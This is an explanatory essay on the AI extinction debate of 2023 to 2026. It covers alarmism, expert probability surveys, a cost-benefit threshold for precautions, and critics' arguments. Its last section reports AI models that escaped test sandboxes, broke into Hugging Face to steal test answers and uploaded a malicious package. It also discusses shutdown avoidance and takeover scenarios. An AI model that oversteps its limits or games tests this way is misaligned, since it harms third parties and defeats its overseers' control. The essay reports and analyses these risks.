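# Is the debate about AI and human extinction constructive? Alarmism, balance and the allocation of safety resources

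## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Since 2023, a growing number of AI researchers and company leaders have said publicly that artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Other researchers, along with journalists and politicians, object. Some think the claim is false or exaggerated, and quite a few think that repeating it does harm whether or not it is true. Much of the dispute is therefore about how people who fear a catastrophe should speak and how everyone else should respond, rather than about AI itself.

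The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post drew over 110 million views that week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Constantin (2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of 150 million in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

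Coxon's complaint was narrower than most headlines suggested. He said the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, and he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he did not call the work fake. Interviewed by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the race would push it to do later. He had been at Anthropic only four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told the public what insiders believe but did not present an argument that they are right.

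The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is much more senior than Coxon, wrote that Coxon's testimony was correct. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

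Politicians in Washington responded within days. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said the capital "needs to wake up", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). President Trump said he had no such concerns. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, but Solender found little urgency among the leadership (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said they thought Coxon was wrong.

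Others criticized the warning itself. A Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Many people read Hubinger's post as a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Serazio (2026) made the marketing accusation at length in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Coxon had already denied it in the post.

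### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, roughly the meaning the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term in 2002. This includes a world where people survive but can never again overrule their machines. From here on, an extinction warning means a public statement that AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave one covering both outcomes the same week he joined the company's board. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Short summaries of his warning can easily omit the condition about alignment.

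Researchers often express their worry as a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Most of these numbers aren't comparable, because people specify different outcomes and deadlines, or none. Hubinger's has an outcome (everyone dead) and a deadline (ten years). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, specified neither when he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, gives 10% to 20%. The Axios account describes this as a chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes it as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. Without a date and an outcome, listeners can learn little from a p(doom) beyond roughly how worried someone is.

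Present harms are those AI systems already cause, including biased decisions, fraud, misinformation, lost jobs and harm to vulnerable users. Two research fields study the harms of AI. AI safety tries to keep capable AI systems from causing severe harm, including by escaping human control. AI ethics centers on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. Many problems belong to both fields. A chatbot that flatters a user in a mental-health crisis causes a present harm, and it is also a small example of a system doing something its developers did not intend. But the fields developed with different conferences and funders, and some of their best-known members have argued publicly with each other since 2023.

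### From the pause letter to the pacing letter

That argument began in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but the labs did not pause. The letter raised both near-term worries, such as propaganda and lost jobs, and the more distant one of losing control over civilization. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers replied within days that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were hurting actual people.

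Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a "global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign and left governments to work out what a "global priority" would involve.

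Some governments tried to address the risks of AI in 2023. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November, shortly after President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The US government's attitude changed in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". "Doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects an AI catastrophe, became a common insult in Washington. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that summer that the doomers' predictions had been wrong, and in October he accused Anthropic of fearmongering to get regulation that would suit it.

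An accident changed the mood again, at least inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

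A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of those labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier means the most advanced systems, and "automated" refers to AI doing AI research, so that each generation of models helps build the next, perhaps faster than people can follow. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on launch day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it.

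This letter differs from the two from 2023. Its signers worked at the companies in question. It warned that AI development might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control it, but it did not use the word "extinction" or ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause, only the option of one. Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race down if they are to survive.

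### Who wants what

People in this dispute differ at least as much in what they want done as in how frightened they are. Most of them hold one of five positions.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants AI development stopped, and he and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His argument starts from the claim, quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. The best-known book-length case for a halt is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title sums up its thesis. Supporters of a ban have to believe both that the danger is large and that governments, including China's, could enforce a ban on each other.

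Amodei is an example of those who want to slow or regulate AI without ending the effort to build it. He runs a company that builds the technology he warns about, which critics find either sinister or absurd. The argument for building it anyway, which the July signers also relied on, is that no company can safely stop alone, because a less careful rival would take the lead. They therefore call for a slowdown that applies to every company at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved some way toward this view. After the Hugging Face break-in he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some legislators do not want to wait for Washington. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier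 AI called on the labs to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks the risks are real but the talk of extinction is badly overstated. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts his report of what people in the labs believe. But he writes that even if a superintelligent machine had a motive, someone would still have to explain how it would annihilate the entire species, and he has never seen that done well. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a related view in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, AI agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He also thinks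 the companies could stop building these with almost no loss of revenue. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, goes much further than either, telling Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that human extinction does not worry him at all.

People who put present harms first object that extinction warnings crowd out attention to those harms. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they are telling the world that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He also argues that the fantasy draws attention from damage AI is already doing. Either claim could be true without the other.

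The remaining camp holds that warnings obstruct a technology that would do enormous good. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it would have saved, which implies that even a sincere warning can lead to deaths. Politicians tend to make the complaint in milder terms. Stan's *'Panic-inducing'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei in October 2026 of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing" comments. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a related argument on the day of the July letter, presenting wide access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) sets the two documents side by side. Zuckerberg described the catastrophe as a handful of companies and governments controlling the future, and a slowdown that only the largest labs could manage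 might bring that closer.

These positions can't be ranked from worried to relaxed, because a person who calls the warnings overblown may well want stricter rules than a person who issues them. Newport rejects the idea that today's kind of agent could become superintelligent on its own, yet he wants Congress to consider acting and supports Marcus's proposed consumer boycott of OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei takes the risk of extinction seriously but continues to build AI.

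### What "constructive" could mean

Because the debate has so many aims, whether it is constructive depends on which aim it is judged by. The complaints above suggest four tests, and a warning can pass one and fail another.

One question in the dispute is whether the warnings are accurate given what is known. Nobody can score an extinction forecast afterward, so the strength of a warning has to be judged against the evidence at the time and the stakes. A 5% chance of fire is reason enough to empty a school, and the teacher who does so is not an alarmist if the building turns out to be fine. Alarmism means warning more strongly than the evidence and the stakes together justify, which an honest person can do. Fearmongering means spreading fear for gain or effect, so the charge is also about motive, and it can apply even when the fear is well founded.

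Seymour's complaint about crowding out is a version of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether news coverage, research or lawmaking on present harms shrinks, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would, when talk of extinction increases. Such talk could also have the opposite effect, if people who become alarmed about one danger from AI start to notice others.

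One test is whether warnings lead to better decisions. Applying it means examining what people did after a warning, whether that made a catastrophe less likely, and what was given up to achieve it. Accuracy does not guarantee a good result, because a true warning might frighten rival governments into racing harder, while an exaggerated one might produce a sensible law. The proposals that followed Coxon's post ranged from Sanders's ban to a bill from Representative Ted Lieu requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in every AI system, and they are unlikely to all be good ideas.

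Part of the dispute is whether warnings about extinction send resources where they do the most good. These warnings affect funding and career choices as well as votes. The people who issue them often add that AI safety is neglected, meaning that it receives few resources for its importance, especially compared with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. Even if that is so, the value of adding resources depends on how much good one more person or dollar would do (the marginal value), not on the average good done so far. If a warning persuades a thousand graduates to enter AI safety, how much that helps depends on whether anyone can train them, and on whether they would otherwise have been building stronger models or catching AI-assisted fraud.

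## When a warning is alarmist

A warning is alarmist when it overstates what the evidence and the stakes support. People often call a warning alarmist because it is frightening, insincere or improbable, or because it turned out wrong, but none of these is the same as overstatement, and some of them aren't faults.

Frightening people is sometimes the right thing to do. A doctor who thinks a mole is probably cancer should tell the patient, even though the news will be upsetting. After Coxon's post, a reporter for Fortune (2026) complained about another doomsday message that leaves the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Anyone who writes for the public should care about that effect, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The sincerity of the person giving the warning doesn't settle the question either, since a locksmith who emphasizes burglary to sell locks may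 still be right about how common it is.

A low probability doesn't make a warning alarmist. Axios noted that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, yet almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

Judging warnings in hindsight causes the most confusion, because a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster never happens. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a 2023 Techdirt article attacking the people behind extinction warnings, Nirit Weiss-Blatt predicts that they won't admit they were wrong if the apocalypse doesn't come. A century without catastrophe would count heavily against someone who put the chance of extinction at 95%, but it is what someone who put the chance at 5% expected. Weiss-Blatt also complains that the warnings come without evidence and without any account of what the remedies would cost, and those objections are relevant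 to whether a warning is alarmist.

### A threshold for sounding the alarm

A small calculation makes the definition usable. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that some precaution removes, and C the cost of that precaution. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay C for certain and still face the risk that remains, so their expected loss is C + p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution pays when it leaves them with the smaller expected loss, which simplifies to:

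p × L × r > C

Suppose a disaster would destroy 100 units of value, and a precaution that uses 1 unit would halve the risk. If p is the probability of disaster without the precaution, the precaution is worth taking when p × 100 × 0.5 exceeds 1, which means when p is above 2%. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% should take the precaution and urge others to take it, while expecting that nothing will happen. At the 2% threshold, 49 of every 50 justified alarms would be followed by no disaster, even if everybody ignored them. If people acted on them, the figure would rise to 99 in 100, because the precaution prevents half the disasters. A long run of alarms without a disaster is therefore compatible with good judgment, provided the potential losses are large and the precautions use little by comparison.

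The calculation always concerns a particular precaution, so the same value of p can justify one demand and not another. Suppose p is 5% and the loss is again 100 units. A testing requirement that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 0.5 units, far more than the 0.02 units lost by imposing it. A worldwide ban that removes nine tenths of the risk is worth 4.5 units, less than the 10 units lost by imposing it. With these invented numbers, it is sensible to call for testing because of a 5% chance, but alarmist to call for a ban. A warning can therefore go wrong by demanding more than p supports, as well as by overstating p.

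Some officials already judge AI risk against a threshold. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports a survey of people who work in national security. Of those surveyed, 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

### What the rule leaves open

The most common objection to the numbers people put into this arithmetic is that C is far too small, because it has to include the benefits people give up. Weiss-Blatt quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who says that doomers live in a "tradeoff-free fantasy land". If a pause delays new medicines by a year, C has to count the people who die waiting for them. Raising C from 1 to 10 in the example lifts the threshold from 2% to 20%, which is higher than most of the estimates below. This is a serious objection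 to a halt, but a weak one to an outside audit before a model's release. Extinction would also eliminate the benefits that a delay only postpones, so anyone who expects large benefits from AI has to raise L along with C.

Critics pay less attention to r, though it is often decisive. If one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the pause may remove almost no risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered and then revise their answers. Its 272 experts thought that pragmatic measures could reduce the worst risks but not eliminate them, and that several would still carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction.

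A huge L can also swamp any evidence. If L includes all the people who might ever live, it could be 100 million units instead of 100, and the threshold falls to one in 50 million. No one can tell a danger with that probability from a danger with none. Philosophers call this trap Pascal's mugging, after a story about a stranger who talks a man out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Someone who thinks AI might save humanity from a future pandemic can also put the same L into the formula and conclude that any slowdown is unforgivable. So neither side should rest its argument on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. Most extinction warnings about AI don't, since the speakers talk in whole percentages, but p may still be a guess.

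People who repeatedly raise alarms can also lose credibility, and C should include that loss. At p = 5%, the precaution in the example avoids 2.5 units of expected loss at a cost of 1 unit, a net gain of 1.5. Suppose one false alarm makes people 10% less likely to act on the next warning of this kind. Each false alarm then causes a further expected loss of 0.15 units, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 2.3%. If the same effect applies to each of the next ten warnings, the threshold rises to nearly 5%.

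There is good evidence that false alarms do harm in at least one field, tornado forecasting. Roughly three in four tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Forecasters still issue the warnings because more people would die without them.

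### The GPT-2 episode

AI has a famous false alarm of its own. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a small version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. Journalists turned this into headlines about an AI that was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and posted a copy.

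By the threshold test, OpenAI's decision to hold back the model was defensible but rather weak, though the headlines were more alarmist than the company. The delay did little harm, since other researchers only had to wait nine months for a model with few practical uses. The feared loss, a flood of convincing junk, was moderate. The weak point is r, because outsiders could rebuild the model with about $50,000 worth of computing. Holding it back could therefore only gain time, which OpenAI had said was part of the point.

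It is harder to say whether the episode damaged anyone's credibility. Critics still bring up GPT-2 mockingly when a company calls a model too risky to release, but people kept listening to warnings. Four years later, hundreds of scientists signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and governments came to Britain's summit. The episode was one small alarm about a much milder danger, and few people outside the technology press noticed it at the time. It suggests that a warner can remain credible after one inexpensive mistake, but it is very weak evidence of what ten years of unfulfilled extinction warnings would do, especially if the precautions were expensive.

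### What AI researchers say the odds are

Nobody has measured p, so the usual substitute is to ask AI researchers. The best-known attempt, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how probable it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

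Other respondents got slightly different versions of the question. The median was again 5% when the question added a deadline of 100 years, but 10% when it asked specifically about humans being unable to control future AI systems. The higher figure is odd, because catastrophe through loss of control is only one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that these estimates are rough.

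The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures that raised the mean to 16.2%. Expected loss rises in proportion to p, so a government that trusts every respondent equally should use the mean. A government that suspects the extreme answers are careless or ideological should use a figure closer to the median. Both the median and the mean are above the 2% threshold in the example.

Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts, which ran it, gives reasons to doubt this in its *FAQ*. It contacted about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, paid participants $50 and got a 15% response rate. The median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result doesn't seem to come from committed worriers.

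Self-selection can distort such numbers when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard, using an adapted version of the same question. Their median answer before the event was around 50%.

The wording of the question is a more serious worry. In a 2023 experiment by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than the other respondents did. AI Impacts replies that this result has been found only once, and that someone who really means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right for people who typed 10% or 50%, but it is less convincing for a respondent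 who had never considered the question and wanted to give a small number.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two researchers who object to the survey. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it might happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, would prefer a careful risk analysis to another attempt to find out how much people should worry.

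AI Impacts concedes much of this. It calls the forecasts rough and unreliable, and admits that respondents may have had some disaster other than literal extinction in mind. It makes the more modest argument that the survey disproves a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey is good evidence against that claim, but it can't show much more.

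The answers are also old. They predate the agents that now write most of the leading labs' code, but researchers still use them as the standard human figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compared them with the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median was 10%, and nine in ten of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. This agreement is not evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing in which these same figures appear repeatedly.

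*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer human survey that asked about policy instead. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favor slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could hold that view whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or 50%, depending on what they think would be lost by slowing down.

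### Why only 3% name extinction as their top worry

The April 2026 *Nature* article *AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?* reported that only about 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry, which looks incompatible with all this. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London study by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026).

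The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI preprints in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number emailed. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3,700 people answered it, and the team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, with 3.4%.

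Both surveys can be right, because Grace and colleagues asked how likely a catastrophe is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to pick the one thing that worries them most. Homeowners asked what most worries them about their house will mention the roof or the mortgage, and hardly any will say fire, though most have fire insurance. If every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, which is already happening, none of them would name extinction in O'Donovan's survey.

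The categories also split up related fears. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3%). Together these add up to 12%, though the true share is probably lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Even 12% is a minority, and other concerns also grow when related categories are combined. Nearly a quarter of the answers, for example, mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

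The samples also differ. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six leading venues, while O'Donovan and colleagues included people from other sciences who only apply AI. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 5% of researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't.

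The 3% figure is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and take it as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. Their finding that 87% think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks is consistent with this. But a person can think the benefits outweigh the risks and still see a 5% chance of disaster, as many respondents to the 2023 survey who expected good outcomes from superhuman AI did.

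All these surveys assume that AI researchers are the right people to ask. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some evidence that skill at building AI doesn't bring knowledge of its risks. In a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea, central to the case for worry, that avoiding shutdown and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried, which weakens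 the case for citing unworried experts as reassurance. The pattern could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject.

### Specialists against forecasters

One alternative is to ask people who are good at predicting things in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that paired specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or two. Participants argued in teams for months and could earn money for persuasive reasoning. The AI specialists' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters.

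On these numbers, the two groups fall on opposite sides of the 2% threshold, so it matters which deserves more trust. The superforecasters' record doesn't obviously transfer to events that are decades away and have never happened. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found the groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who underestimate how fast AI improves may underestimate its dangers too. However, those who did better on the short-term questions weren't noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

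In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spend weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The discussion didn't close the gap. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The best short-term test they could find was whether outside evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would cause harm. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, and the worried group saw a 40% chance.

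In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar diagnosis. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, and compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. The disputes came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. In the threshold test, this means they agree about L but not about p.

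Evidence could eventually settle that disagreement, at least in principle. The *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) review points to one attempt to speed this up, in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a panel of experts to see which of them change their minds when something new happens.

### The skeptics' best arguments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should ignore these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. People trust a forecaster's judgment when it has been right before, but nobody can build a track record on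 an event that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a precise-looking number hides how little anyone knows about the risk, though they don't conclude that the risk is zero.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall likens the probability estimates of people in the labs to late-night talk in a dormitory, but he adds that readers shouldn't laugh the warnings off.

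AI Impacts answers that guessing is unavoidable. A government that rushes a technology is betting on a guess just as much as one that regulates it, and the considered guesses of many informed people are often better than one official's unspoken hunch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar reply after listing individual estimates as high as Yampolskiy's 99.9%. This does show that a government can't escape the question by refusing to name a p, because doing nothing amounts to acting as if p were below the threshold. But it doesn't show that the published guesses are any good, and Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on that point.

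It is sensible to prefer precautions that pass the test across a wide range of guesses about the risk. In the example, someone who trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% should give up at most 0.19 units to halve the risk, while someone who trusts 5% should give up at most 2.5. They disagree about a ban, but both should give up 0.02 units for the testing requirement, which removes a tenth of the risk.

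Marcus challenges p on different grounds, complaining that nobody has properly explained how a superintelligence would kill everyone. He expects superintelligence eventually, but he doesn't believe that machines want to take over now or will soon. He makes the same complaint even when he assumes that nobody could unplug them. He thinks the people who warn of extinction are imagining a war between humans and machines while knowing almost nothing about how wars work. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt at an explanation he has seen, but he still finds its account of how humanity dies weak.

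Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, a 40% chance that its goals conflict with ours if it arrives, and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of permanently losing control. The missing step is to multiply that by the chance that the machines then kill everybody. If that chance is 50%, the risk of extinction is 5%. If it is 2%, because humans are numerous, scattered and hard to wipe out, the risk is 0.2%, well below the threshold in the example.

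Some analysts have tried to supply the step. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often works for the US military, examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that it definitely could by any of these routes, but they could not rule it out. An AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to deceive people, and a way to keep running without humans to maintain it. The last condition is hard to meet, which partly supports Marcus's view, at least for the next few years.

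Yudkowsky and Soares have two replies. The first is that a person can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will make. That is true, but people know it from thousands of games with fixed rules, and losing a game is different from extinction. Their second reply is better. Humans have wiped out many species without hating them, by taking over their land, and a superintelligence that covered the planet with power plants and factories could do the same to humans. This still requires an enormous industrial expansion that people can't interrupt, but not the war that Marcus finds so implausible.

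His argument also doesn't affect the 10% chance of permanently losing control, which is an existential risk too. So he has a strong case against people who say flatly that AI will kill everyone, but a weaker one against those who warn that humanity may lose control for good. Speakers who mean loss of control should say so, because listeners will reasonably take "kill us all" literally.

### What the 2026 break-ins add

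Evidence about uncontrolled AI came mostly from thought experiments and staged tests until the summer of 2026, when it began to include real intrusions. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of a larger group of agents working together. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that outsiders could reconstruct the episode because the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing.

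Other companies found similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

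These incidents make three steps in the argument for danger more believable, each of which a skeptic could have called speculation before this summer. Models can get into real systems that belong to well-run companies. Developers who know about the danger still make ordinary mistakes that let models out. A model with a task may keep going past limits that any sensible employee would notice.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The companies had asked the models to hack, so the models did not come up with the idea of attacking computers. They were trying to get test answers and points, and nothing suggests they were trying to gain power over people. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, an AI that threatened humanity would have to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The International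 AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, concluded in 2026 that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, though it came out months before the break-ins. IST's description of the incidents as "loss of control of frontier models" is fair for what happened in a test, but "loss of control" can also mean humanity losing control of its future, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

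How far the incidents should raise someone's estimate of the risk depends on where they started, so people can learn honestly from the same events and still disagree. Suppose, generously, that such break-ins are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who began at 5% should move to about 14%, while someone who began at the superforecasters' 0.38% should move to about 1.1%, still below the 2% threshold. Many skeptics would say the ratio is closer to one, since Newport and others think agents with hacking tools are dangerous but don't think they lead to superintelligence.

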